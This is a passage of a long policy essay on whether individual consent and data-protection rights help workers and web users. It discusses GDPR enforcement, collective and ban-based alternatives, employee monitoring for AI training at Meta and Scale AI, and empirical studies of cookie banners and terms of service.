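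Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025) calls access a "tool of counter-power" and says that the proposed limits on this right closely follow the demands of industry lobbyists. If so, companies evidently find the right burdensome, which is some evidence that it affects them. But they might object just as strongly to expensive paperwork that helped nobody.

Organisations that are allowed to bring a case still have to fund it. The money from GDPR fines goes to the state whose authority leads the case, so an organisation that spends years on a complaint gets no share of the resulting fine. Other people protected by the case can benefit without contributing. Few organisations are likely to take on large cases under these conditions, and noyb says that almost 40% of the value of all GDPR fines between 2018 and 2023 resulted from its own litigation. This shows that a determined group can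 achieve a lot with rights that belong to individuals, but also that much of the system's deterrent effect might disappear if one group ran out of money. Unions have a steadier income from their members, but many of the workers with the least bargaining power do not belong to one.

### What would count against this view

Defenders of this view could explain away any failure by saying that nobody enforced the right, so the fair test is what happened when somebody did. A court might rule that a platform unlawfully let software dismiss its drivers. If the platform then adds a reviewer who approves every dismissal, or continues under another legal ground, the drivers are no better off. A pattern of such results would be strong evidence against this view. So would findings that other firms ignore rulings and fines against their competitors, or that workers backed by a union or charity do no better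 than workers who complain alone.

The view could also be correct but of little use to weak parties. Enforced rights might reliably help people, yet cases might remain so rare, slow or dependent on donors that most firms could safely ignore them.

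## The views that would replace individual rights

Critics and defenders of individual rights disagree about how much one person can achieve with them. Some writers would take the decision away from the individual by giving it to a union or public body, having legislators forbid the worst practices, or letting organisations use data by default, with safeguards and a right to object.

### Putting the right in collective hands

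The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual permission is the wrong basis for governing data, because companies collect data about one person largely to predict or influence the behaviour of others.

She imagines a company that sells police software for recognising gang tattoos. The FBI gives the company access to its database of tattoo photographs, which includes one taken of Adam in prison. The software later leads officers to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and that would protect Ben too.

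But suppose Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related to help identify other members. The company buys the website and trains its software on the pictures. Adam has agreed to this and approves of the result, yet the police still detain Ben. A stronger consent right for Adam would make no difference to Ben.

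Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company "vertical" and his relation to Ben "horizontal". In her view, data law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, while companies make much of their money from horizontal ones. The warehouse employer could also benefit from horizontal relations by training its scoring software on volunteers at one site and using it to judge workers at another.

Her argument also helps explain why individuals have so little bargaining power over data. One person's records add almost nothing to a large dataset, so a company loses almost nothing if she refuses to share them. As Solove also noted, the company may be able to assess her from other people's data anyway. In another of Viljoen's examples, a company infers that a woman is probably in early pregnancy from traits she shares with women it knows to be pregnant.

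Viljoen would therefore have democratic institutions decide what data to collect and why. She compares two imaginary bodies that record every household's water use. Watercorp, a private company, might use the data to raise prices at peak times or sell insights to insurers. Waterorg, a public authority in a drought-prone area, wants to share out scarce water fairly, and the poorest districts face the worst shortages. A rule based only on each household's consent treats these two projects alike. It also lets households opt out of Waterorg's survey, which makes its plans less accurate for everyone. Viljoen concludes that Waterorg's collection can be legitimate even if compulsory, as long as residents have a real say in its purposes. She would still keep some individual rights, such as a right not to be picked out from data meant to show trends across a population.

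Several kinds of organisation could exercise collective control. Unions can bargain over monitoring, and Viljoen describes labour activists who collect workers' own data to document wage theft and safety violations. In Germany, an employer that wants to introduce technology that monitors staff needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. In a data trust, trustees manage the pooled data rights of many people and negotiate for them. Viljoen warns that such trusts usually represent only the people who supply the data, which would give Adam a voice but not Ben.

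In the warehouse example, monitoring is worth €100 a month per worker to the employer and costs each worker €60, but a worker who refuses alone loses her job. If a union can block the cameras for all 200 workers, nobody has to refuse alone, and the employer stands to lose €20,000 a month. The employer might then agree to pay each worker €80 a month to accept monitoring, which is €20 more than it costs the worker.

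However, the union's interests may differ from those of some workers. Suppose that €60 is only the average, and that 150 workers would give up €30 a month to avoid the cameras while the other 50 would give up €150. The deal leaves each worker in the majority €50 better off and each in the minority €70 worse off, and it would pass a vote by three to one. An individual right to refuse without penalty would have protected the minority.

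About 77% of workers across the EU do not belong to a union, according to *Data Laws at Work*. Collective agreements often cover non-members too, so membership understates how many people unions can help, but such low membership is still a reason not to rely on unions alone.

### Prohibiting the practice

Dubal, who wrote that article, would bring back an older approach to regulating work. Minimum-wage law forbids employers to pay less than a set amount, and safety law sets standards for machines. Both go further than requiring employers to tell workers what they will earn or warn them of danger. Dubal would therefore bar automated systems from setting wages, deciding the rules for dismissal or dismissing anyone.

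She thinks transparency cannot achieve this, partly because employers can easily change their software. James Farrar, a former Uber driver who founded Worker Info Exchange, told her: "We understand the logic and then the rule changes." A ban on automated dismissal would still apply after the software changes.

Dubal would keep transparency but make it a duty employers owe whether or not workers request it. Employers would have to assess their systems regularly and submit to outside audits, and private parties could sue employers that failed to comply. She would also extend the law to grouped data, closing a gap that Viljoen's argument helps to explain. Without this change, a platform can group drivers who reject similar numbers of rides, allocate work by group, and argue that the group's data is not anyone's personal data.

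Solove similarly supports placing duties on organisations. Crochat's *Book Review “On Privacy and Technology”, by Solove, Daniel J. (2025)* quotes his complaint that an organisation with consent "can do nearly anything it wants with a person's data". A ban removes the employer's reason to extract consent, because the worker's signature can no longer permit the banned practice.

For a worker with few alternatives, this is a large advantage. If the law banned the warehouse cameras, she would avoid a €60 loss without having to complain, bargain or find another job. In practice, the ban may protect her more than a right to refuse without penalty would. An inspector can see a camera, but it is much harder to prove that an employer held back a pay rise because someone refused. In theory, the right would be better, because she could also choose to accept the cameras for a price.

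Bans on automated decisions are harder to police than bans on cameras. An employer could tell a manager to approve every dismissal the software recommends. The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR raises the same problem. Legislators could instead ban the outcome, for example by forbidding employers to dismiss workers just for ranking in the bottom quarter. That would be harder to evade, but it would also restrict human managers.

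A more basic objection is that bans are blunt and override people who would willingly agree. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gives the example of car insurance in his forthcoming book *Why Fear Data*. Some insurers offer lower premiums to customers who let them record how they brake, accelerate and use their phones while driving. California allows insurers to track only the number of miles driven, even if drivers agree to more. He estimates from the research that tracking reduces fatal accidents by about 30% and could save 1,200 lives a year in California.

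That estimate is uncertain because it applies results from people who chose tracking to everyone else. In one study he cites, fatal accidents fell by 4.61% when 9% of policyholders enrolled, and he calculates that those who enrolled cut their own fatal accidents by 51%. But he also thinks they were probably safer than average already. If so, they accounted for less than 9% of fatal accidents before enrolling, and their own rate must have fallen by more than 51%. An effect that large suggests that something else contributed. Still, losing even a much smaller reduction in deaths would be a serious drawback of California's rule.

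The objection is weaker in the workplace. A driver who refuses tracking pays the standard premium, while a worker who refuses monitoring may lose her income, so a workplace ban overrides fewer free choices. The driver's choice may also become less free over time. As careful drivers enrol in tracking, those who remain on the standard premium look riskier, and insurers can charge them more. This is another case of Viljoen's horizontal relations, since other people's consent raises premiums for those who refuse.

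### Using data by default

Ben-Shahar opposes many permission requirements as well as bans. He and Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, are leading critics of mandated disclosure, laws that make organisations give people information, for example through consent forms, to help them decide. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that the two had overreached and ignored many situations where disclosure often seems to work.

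Even if Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) are right about disclosure, it does not follow that organisations should be free to use data without asking. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they urged policymakers to consider which problems need a serious regulatory response and what would help. For some problems that could be a ban, as Dubal proposes. The case for using data by default also needs evidence that asking for permission prevents valuable uses.

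Ben-Shahar finds much of this evidence in medical research. In one study, 96% of patients agreed to follow-up analysis of their data when they could do so orally, but only 34% agreed after the US medical privacy law HIPAA made the process more formal. Those who still agreed were older and had lower death rates, so the sample was also less representative. Many of the patients who did not agree may simply not have replied. Ben-Shahar objects that a consent rule treats their silence as a refusal, even if they would not have minded.

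He also cites an estimate that lengthy consent forms delayed a trial of a heart attack treatment by eight months and led to nearly 9,000 deaths. This is weaker support for his view of data because patients in that trial were taking an experimental treatment. They had more reason to want a full explanation than people whose existing records a researcher wants to analyse.

Ben-Shahar would place safeguards on how organisations use data instead of restricting its collection. Police could use facial recognition, for example, but would have to treat a match as a lead, not as proof. The Marketing Science Institute, which brings companies and academics together, makes a related argument in a white paper. MSI (2024) argues that privacy rules can make data less useful to consumers as well as firms, and that personalised marketing does not simply transfer value between them. The paper leaves aside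 legal arguments for privacy as a fundamental right, so it does not address the view that privacy should be protected even at some economic cost.

Ben-Shahar would make tracking in cars compulsory, like seat belts, rather than give people a right to object. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal is closer to an opt-out model. It would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data but give people an unconditional right to object.

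Whether an opt-out protects people better than a consent rule depends on how much they mind the use of their data and how hard it is to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gains €3 from using each person's posts. Each user would pay €5 to prevent this, but objecting takes time worth €6 to them. Nobody objects, so each user loses €5 while the platform gains €3. Now suppose that users do not mind, but answering a request for consent takes as much time as objecting did. Nobody answers, so a consent rule blocks a harmless use worth €3 per user.

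The platform designs the form, so it has some control over how much time and effort it takes to object or agree. It gains from making the objection process slow and hard to find under an opt-out rule, and from making agreement quick under a consent rule.

Critics say that letting companies use personal data by default favours whoever already holds the data. The company can start using it at once without having to offer anything in return, while each person must find out what is happening and then act. Objecting may achieve little if the company has already trained a model on that person's data.

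Ben-Shahar accepts that companies keep most of the money they make from people's data, but he doubts that privacy rights would change this. He would rather make it easier to switch companies. An industry-wide bureau could hold drivers' records, so a careful driver could take her history to a rival insurer and get a discount immediately. Having that better alternative would give her more bargaining power with her current insurer. A similar bureau for workers would be riskier, because an unfair productivity score could follow someone to every new employer.

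Ben-Shahar and Viljoen agree that the main harms of data fall on society but disagree about how to treat them. Ben-Shahar compares these harms to pollution, which regulators can limit without closing the factory. Viljoen rejects the comparison because a factory owner would gladly eliminate the pollution if doing so cost nothing, while a data company would not want to lose its ability to draw conclusions about one person from data about another, which is a large part of what it sells. If she is right, effective safeguards for people like Ben would often reduce the company's profits, giving it reason to resist them.

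### The facts in dispute

The disagreements between all these views, including those of Doctorow and Kaminski, depend largely on eight factual questions:

1. Can workers refuse consent without suffering for it? Dubal and Moore think most cannot, whatever the law says about consent being "freely given".
2. Can users refuse cookie banners and terms of service, and do they get better terms if they try?
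3. Do opt-outs from AI training reach the people they are meant to protect, or does the power to object mostly belong to publishers and platforms?
4. When AI developers have to pay for permission, how much of the money goes to the people who made the work? Doctorow expects the intermediaries to take most of it.
5. Does contesting an automated decision change the result, or does a human reviewer usually just confirm it?
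6. Do explanations give people leverage, for example by helping them to win a claim or bargain for better treatment?
7. Do regulators make up for the bargaining power that individuals lack? Kaminski's case for rights is much stronger if they do, or if courts can fill the gap.
8. Do collective agreements, unwaivable rights and bans leave weaker parties better off than rights they must use alone or can sign away?

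## Whether workers can refuse consent

Regulators in the EU and the UK largely agree with Dubal and Moore that most workers cannot freely refuse their employer. The European Data Protection Board and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, generally advise employers against relying on consent. European employers therefore usually choose another legal ground, which they can do without asking anyone. How well this protects workers depends on how strictly someone checks that ground.

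### When the employer uses another ground

In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a subsidiary of the accountancy firm PwC €150,000 over its requirement that employees consent to the use of their data. The company was using the data to carry out employment contracts, meet legal obligations and run its business, and the GDPR provides grounds other than consent for all of these. The authority found that the company had given employees the false impression that it was relying on their consent, and had never told them the real grounds.

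The authority gave PwC three months to correct this but did not tell it to stop using the data. Once PwC named the right legal grounds, it could carry on much as before. Its employees gained little beyond honest information, but they lost nothing, because the consent form had never given them a real choice.

Other legal grounds can protect workers more than this case suggests, because an employer cannot meet their tests just by getting a signature. An employer that relies on legitimate interest, for example, must show that it needs the data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024) say that employers and other controllers should neither treat this ground as a "last resort" nor choose it automatically.

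The ICO applied a test of this kind to Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK. Serco used face and fingerprint scans to record when staff started and finished work. It relied on its contracts with staff and on legitimate interest, not on consent, arguing that sign-in sheets and cards were open to error and abuse. Data protection law gives extra protection to biometric data (measurements of the body that identify a person), so Serco needed a further justification, and it cited its obligations as an employer.

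In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco and several associated trusts to stop taking biometric scans of their employees. They had scanned more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. The ICO found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when it could use ID cards or fobs. Serco had also presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid, without actively offering an alternative, and the ICO thought staff were unlikely to feel able to say no.

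A test of necessity protected these workers better than a rule accepting their signed consent would have, because Serco could easily have collected signatures from people who depended on it for their wages. The order also affected other employers. The Guardian reported that Virgin Active had since removed biometric scanners from 32 sites and that another leisure operator, 1Life, was removing its own. Staff at those companies benefited without having to complain, as defenders of enforcement would predict.

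However, Serco had been scanning its staff for several years before the order, and the order brought them no compensation. An employer carries out the legitimate-interest test itself, and a regulator may never see the result unless someone complains.

Even a well-enforced test gives a worker less than a right to refuse without penalty would. If a regulator decided that the warehouse employer's interest outweighed the worker's, she would have to accept the cameras and would get nothing in return. With a right to refuse, she could hold out for payment.

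The Digital Omnibus could also take some data outside these tests, which apply only to personal data. As Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* explains, the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. An employer can identify its own staff, so the GDPR would still bind it. But the law might no longer bind an AI developer that bought the staff's keystroke records without names. The member states want to keep the existing definition, so this change may never happen.

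### Illinois, where the employer can insist on a signature

Illinois gives workers a right to consent but lets employers make signing compulsory. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that wants to collect people's fingerprints or face scans must first tell them in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and must get a "written release". For workers, the Act defines this as "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". Illinois therefore accepts consent given under the kind of pressure that would usually make it invalid under the GDPR.

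Some of the Act's protections do not depend on what a worker signs. A company may not sell her biometric data, and it must destroy the data within three years of its last contact with her. She can sue for $1,000 if a company negligently breaks the Act, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue without showing that the violation harmed them.

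Many employers had never asked for a release, so their workers were able to claim money for scans they could not have refused. The fast-food chain White Castle required staff to scan their fingerprints to use its computers and see their payslips, but a manager alleged that it did not ask for her consent until 2018. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled in her case that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. It later settled for about $9.4 million, or just under $1,000 each before legal fees.

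The railway company BNSF agreed to pay $75 million, or about $1,600 per driver before fees, to settle a similar case over fingerprints it had collected from some 45,600 truck drivers at its yard gates. Workers in Illinois received money that Serco's staff did not. But Serco had to stop scanning, while an Illinois employer can continue once its workers have signed consent forms.

In August 2024 the state amended the Act so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. A worker who clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year makes 500 scans. At $1,000 a scan, her employer could previously have owed her $500,000 for one year. Now it owes her at most $1,000 for collecting the fingerprint, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. For a warehouse with 200 workers, the maximum for a year of negligent violations fell from $100 million to $200,000.

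That is probably still enough to make an employer collect the signatures, especially since the amendment also allows electronic ones. But it gives the employer no reason to let anyone refuse, because the amendment kept the words "condition of employment".

An American worker who refuses may have a stronger claim under a different law, the ban on religious discrimination. Beverly Butcher, a coal miner in West Virginia, would not use a hand scanner because he associated it with the Mark of the Beast in the Bible. His employer, Consol Energy, refused to exempt him, although it let two workers with injured hands type their numbers on a keypad instead. He retired, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, sued the company on his behalf. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $587,000, because discrimination law obliged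 the company to accommodate his religion, though it would have given no such claim to a colleague who merely disliked being scanned.

In March 2021 Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that Amazon delivery drivers across the United States had to sign a "biometric consent" form or lose their work. The form covered cameras in the vans that could confirm who was driving, and data on movements such as speed and braking. The drivers worked for small Amazon delivery contractors, which had little power to offer them different terms.

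Amazon said that accidents fell by 48% in a pilot of the cameras. The cameras may well have made drivers safer, but the consent form did not, because drivers who signed it got the same camera that Amazon would have installed without it. One driver who objected told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that he had quit. The form was more useful to Amazon, since it supplied the written release that the Illinois Act requires.

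### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The Illinois Act does not cover keystrokes or mouse clicks, and no federal law gives private-sector employees a general right to refuse monitoring on company computers. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would record keystrokes and mouse clicks on its US employees' computers to train AI agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, would also take periodic screenshots. A memo told employees that they could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work".

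Meta used a tool that tracked employees' mouse clicks to teach its models basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reports that the tool covered roughly 200 apps and websites, including Google Docs and LinkedIn. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that US employees could not opt out.

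In their *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, some employees alleged that executives had received a "selective opt-out" and that nobody had shown staff a completed privacy review. If they were right about the executives, the people with the most power at Meta could refuse consent while most of their subordinates could not.

In May, employees left flyers in several US offices calling Meta's tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). A petition demanded that Meta collect no such data for AI training. More than 1,500 people had signed it by early June, according to Quartz (2026).

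In a memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*, Meta then said it had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and "wanting more control over when capturing happens". It began letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Someone without an exemption would have had to pause it 16 times in a row to avoid being recorded during an eight-hour day, if the software allowed that. The petition's supporters said the changes did not go far enough.

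Meta suspended the whole programme on 22 June for a different reason. It had discovered that anyone at the company could read data the tool had collected. The exposed records filled 45,000 database tables and included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. A spokesperson said Meta had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data.

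In mid-September the programme was still suspended and the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not cancelled the programme but indicated that participation would be optional if it returned.

The law made the largest difference to Meta's European staff, whom the company excluded from the start. The Next Web attributes the exclusion to the GDPR. Meta had the same use for its US and European employees' data, so the contrast between them is unusually good evidence of the law's effect, although other differences, such as Europe's works councils, may also have influenced Meta. The European employees were protected without having to refuse anything or bring a complaint.

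The exclusion had a serious gap. In late May, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that the tool captured US employees' emails and messages with anyone, including colleagues in Europe. Meta had told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead EU regulator, that the tool did not monitor European staff. The company described the European messages as accidental overflow. noyb argued that feeding an employee's chat into an AI model was incompatible with the purpose for which she had written it. The Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June.

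Better consent rights for US staff would not have closed this gap. Even if a Meta employee in California had freely agreed to the recording, the tool would still have captured what a colleague in Dublin wrote to her. Viljoen used Adam and Ben to illustrate this problem, in which one person's consent exposes someone else.

Employees probably won the pauses and exemptions through collective pressure. Meta had offered neither to ordinary staff at launch, and it responded directly to their complaints in its memo. But the employees had no legal power to block the programme, and only about 2% of Meta's worldwide workforce signed the petition. The concessions were correspondingly modest, since employees still had to request exemptions and Meta decided whether to grant them.

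Individual consent achieved the least. At launch, employees could avoid the recording only by quitting, and Meta's upcoming mass layoffs made it a bad time to look for another job. Even a highly paid engineer had little leverage alone, because Meta could train its models almost as well without her keystrokes.

The data leak ended the recording, not any of these three forces, although the petition may have made Meta quicker to suspend the programme. The petition's organisers had warned that the tool would inevitably collect sensitive data, and WIRED reported that some employees thought the leak proved the organisers right. It is unclear whether the protests or the leak led Meta to say that a revived programme would be optional. Letting workers opt out in future would not affect the data Meta has already collected, and the company has not said whether it trained any models on that data.

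### Scale AI's Outlier platform

A similar dispute has since reached European regulators, this time over Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Scale runs Outlier, a website where freelancers write prompts and rank and correct chatbots' answers. It classes them as independent contractors and pays them by the task. noyb puts their number at more than 900,000 in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026).

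On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale on behalf of individual Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It objects to software that tracks workers while they work and sends details of their activity to companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and to repeated identity checks that require them to submit images of their faces. It also says that Scale never answered access requests from four workers.

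EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the filings Reuters reviewed mention up to 19 trackers. The French complaint alleges that one of them logged a worker's cursor movements and typing. If so, Outlier's freelancers in Europe have experienced something close to the monitoring that Meta excluded its own European employees from.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and that contributors must consent to them. It also said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately.

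For at least one kind of monitoring, Scale relies on legitimate interest and expressly not on GDPR consent. This monitoring uses a separate tool that, on some projects, takes an image of the worker's screen about once a minute. Popular AI (2026) examined the company's August 2026 notice about the tool in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. A worker has to click a prompt to share her screen, but Scale treats that click as technical permission only.

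A worker can decline screen recording and stay on Outlier, but she cannot then start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. How much income she loses depends on what other work the site offers. In a hypothetical case where she could find 20 hours of work a week across all projects but only 5 on those without recording, refusing would cost her three-quarters of her income from the site. Some workers told Eastern Eye that their earnings were inconsistent and that tasks could disappear without notice, which would make it harder to turn down a monitored project. Scale replied that contributors choose when and how they take part.

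Consent matters more for the trackers because EU electronic privacy rules require a company to get a person's consent before placing or reading one on her device, unless it is strictly necessary for a service she has asked for. Legitimate interest is not enough. Scale would need to show either that contributors freely agreed to the trackers or that the site could not work without them. Fraud prevention might justify some, but it is harder to see why ranking chatbot answers requires a connection to LinkedIn or TikTok.

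If contributors had to accept the trackers to access paid work, their consent was probably invalid, for the same reasons that apply to employees. Scale would get little support from the EU's Platform Work Directive if it argued that its contractors are more independent than employees, because the directive does not treat platform workers' consent as automatically free either.

No regulator had ruled on the complaints by 3 November 2026. Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The workers do not have to wait for one country's regulator to act first, but the four authorities could reach different conclusions. noyb has asked them to investigate and to consider fines. Its three main grievances do not include the screen-recording tool, so even if the complaints succeed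 in full, a worker might still have to choose between being recorded and losing a paid session.

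## Whether users can refuse cookie banners and terms of service

Individual consent should be most likely to work for cookie banners, because a visitor who refuses one risks far less than a worker who refuses her employer's cameras. The visitor can usually keep reading the page, and if she can't, another site may offer something similar.

Cookies are small files that a website and its advertising partners store in a browser. Many of them let an advertiser recognise the same person on different sites, which requires that person's consent under EU and UK law. Many websites ask for consent with a ready-made banner from a firm called a consent management platform. When someone opens a page, the platform's software shows the banner unless it finds an earlier answer. It stores the answer as a short code that the site's advertising partners can read. The code often follows a format from IAB Europe,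 an advertising trade body. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) describes IAB Europe's framework as the de facto standard for EU banners.

The platforms' customers are websites, many of which earn more from visitors they can track. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) therefore suspect, in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, that platforms using the trade body's framework may care more about high consent rates than about privacy.

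### How a banner's design changes the answer

An early experiment showed how strongly banner design affects consent. Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German shopping site and recorded what almost 83,000 visitors did. Some banners listed the kinds of tracking or the companies involved, with a box beside each. Fewer than 0.1% of visitors accepted everything when the boxes started empty, compared with about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users when the boxes were already ticked.

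The researchers compared this with records from about 2,000 websites that used a platform called Cookiebot. Among visitors who answered those banners, 5.6% accepted all tracking when no box was ticked in advance, compared with 98.8% when every box was. A high consent rate can therefore reveal little about what people want.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent banners into the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though participants could still refuse on a later page. The sample was small and consisted mostly of students. The researchers also examined 680 popular UK sites in September 2019 and found that half had no "reject all" button at all and only 11.8% met three minimal legal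 conditions.

Some people also overestimate the consequences of refusing. When Utz and colleagues asked visitors what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site. Another 12 thought the site would behave as if they had accepted. Those who expect to lose access may accept because they see no alternative, even on a site that would let them in if they declined.

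Banners have improved since then, though many still favour acceptance. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined about 2,500 sites in December 2024 for *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* and found fully compliant banners on 45% of the relevant ones. They then used a computer-vision model to estimate which parts of each banner attract the eye. On 38% of the compliant banners, the design drew more attention to the button that permits tracking.

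For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) crawled websites from the UK in May 2026 and found 1,058 cookie banners. A third offered no direct way to refuse, and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting. The most visited sites may do better. The UK regulator, the ICO, reports in *Our action on cookies gives 40 million people greater control online* that 979 of the top 1,000 passed its checks, 564 of them after it intervened.

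Clearer wording would help only a little. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the banners of 200 websites, lowering the reading level from a college graduate's to a 12-year-old's. But they could not supply facts that the original banners had left out.

A visitor can refuse a cookie banner without understanding or even answering it. Bećirović and colleagues cite an analytics firm's 2023 study in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25% accepted everything and only 5% clicked to reject. If the sites treated ignoring or closing the banner as a refusal, roughly three-quarters of those visitors avoided tracking.

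### Tracking after a refusal

In the UK, refusing prevents most of the tracking that would follow acceptance. Clarke and Mehrnezhad counted cookies, and requests to known trackers, before and after their software answered each banner:

| Per site | Before any answer | After accepting | After refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracker requests | 43.4 | 218.5 | 44.5 |
| Median tracker requests | 16 | 51 | 18 |
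| Average cookies | 12.7 | 50.6 | 12.8 |

On average, a visitor who refuses cookies encounters about 80% fewer tracker requests than one who accepts them. The comparison is rough because the software could not accept or refuse on every site, so the two averages cover different sets of sites. But on the 590 sites where it could do both, refusing led to fewer requests on 451 and more on 38.

Refusing does not eliminate tracking. On 62% of the sites where the software refused, the number of requests rose slightly or substantially above its starting level. Some of the remaining requests may be lawful, since the UK now allows certain low-risk analytics without consent, but others probably are not.

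A comparison between countries gives a better idea of how much the right itself protects users. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 popular websites from ten countries. The sites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers on average when the visit came from the EU. In a smaller test of 36 sites from Germany, leaving the banner unanswered cut trackers by 48.5%. The law may not explain the whole gap between countries, because advertisers may value some countries' visitors more than others'. Still, these results are good evidence that the law protects people who do nothing.

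California lets companies track website visitors until they opt out. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 websites from the state in late 2025 and tried opting out through banners, a browser-wide signal and the advertising industry's own codes. Every method reduced advertising trackers only slightly, partly because 82.7% of the advertisers never received a code recording the visitor's choice.

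Other measurements in California had similar results. *PrivAudit* (2026) found that on websites covered by the state's privacy law, rejecting cookies lowered the median number of cookies from 23 to 22. An audit described in 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* found that 55% of sites set advertising cookies after an opt-out, though the three companies disputed it.

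Even in Europe, accepting cookies on one site can weaken later refusals on others. Suppose a woman accepts cookies on a recipe site, and a tracker stores an identification number in her browser. If she then opens a health site that uses the same tracker, her browser may send the number before she has answered that site's banner. Rasaii and colleagues tested this in 2024 by accepting banners on one set of sites and then visiting another. On about half of the second set, the browser sent at least one such cookie to a tracker before the visitor had answered the banner.

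Refusing on the second site had no immediate effect, although about a quarter of these cookies stopped after the page was reloaded. Sites that used a consent management platform sent 6.9 times as many of these cookies as sites with their own banners. Sites with more advertising may be more likely to use such a platform, so the difference does not show that the platforms caused the tracking.

Withdrawing consent has a similar weakness. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) explains that when a user withdraws consent on a website, the industry's framework does not actively notify the trackers that already hold her data. They can keep using it on their own servers, although this is no longer legal.

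### Why reading the terms would not help

Cookie banners at least prompt users for an answer, whereas opening an account usually counts as agreeing to the terms of service in full. In a study published in 2014, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only about 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence agreement for at least one second. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) cites this figure as part of a long record of similar findings.

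People miss even absurd terms. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child in exchange for access. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% failed to notice these clauses.

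Nobody would enforce the clause about the child, and students taking part in university research may have been less careful than usual. Ignoring the terms is also a sensible way to save time. Pasquale and Carter mention an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take about 40 minutes a day.

In theory, users who read the terms could protect those who don't, but only if enough of them leave to make a harmful clause unprofitable. Suppose a platform adds a clause letting it sell users' posts. In this hypothetical, it earns an extra €1 a year from each user who stays and loses €20 for each user who leaves. The platform would drop the clause if at least 48 of every 1,000 users left over it. But if only two in 1,000 read the terms and both leave, the platform loses €40, earns €998 and keeps the clause.

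Readers also need a workable alternative to accepting the terms. Almost no platform would negotiate better ones with them. According to Pasquale and Carter, platforms write their terms to satisfy regulators and courts rather than individual users. Someone who reads a clause and dislikes it must therefore accept it or leave. Leaving a social network means losing contact with the people there, so even a user who fully understands the terms may stay.

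### Posts sold for AI training

Reddit's users own what they post, but its terms give the company a permanent, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. People accepted similar terms for years before AI developers began paying for conversations as training data. In early 2024 Reddit told investors it had signed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit that May.

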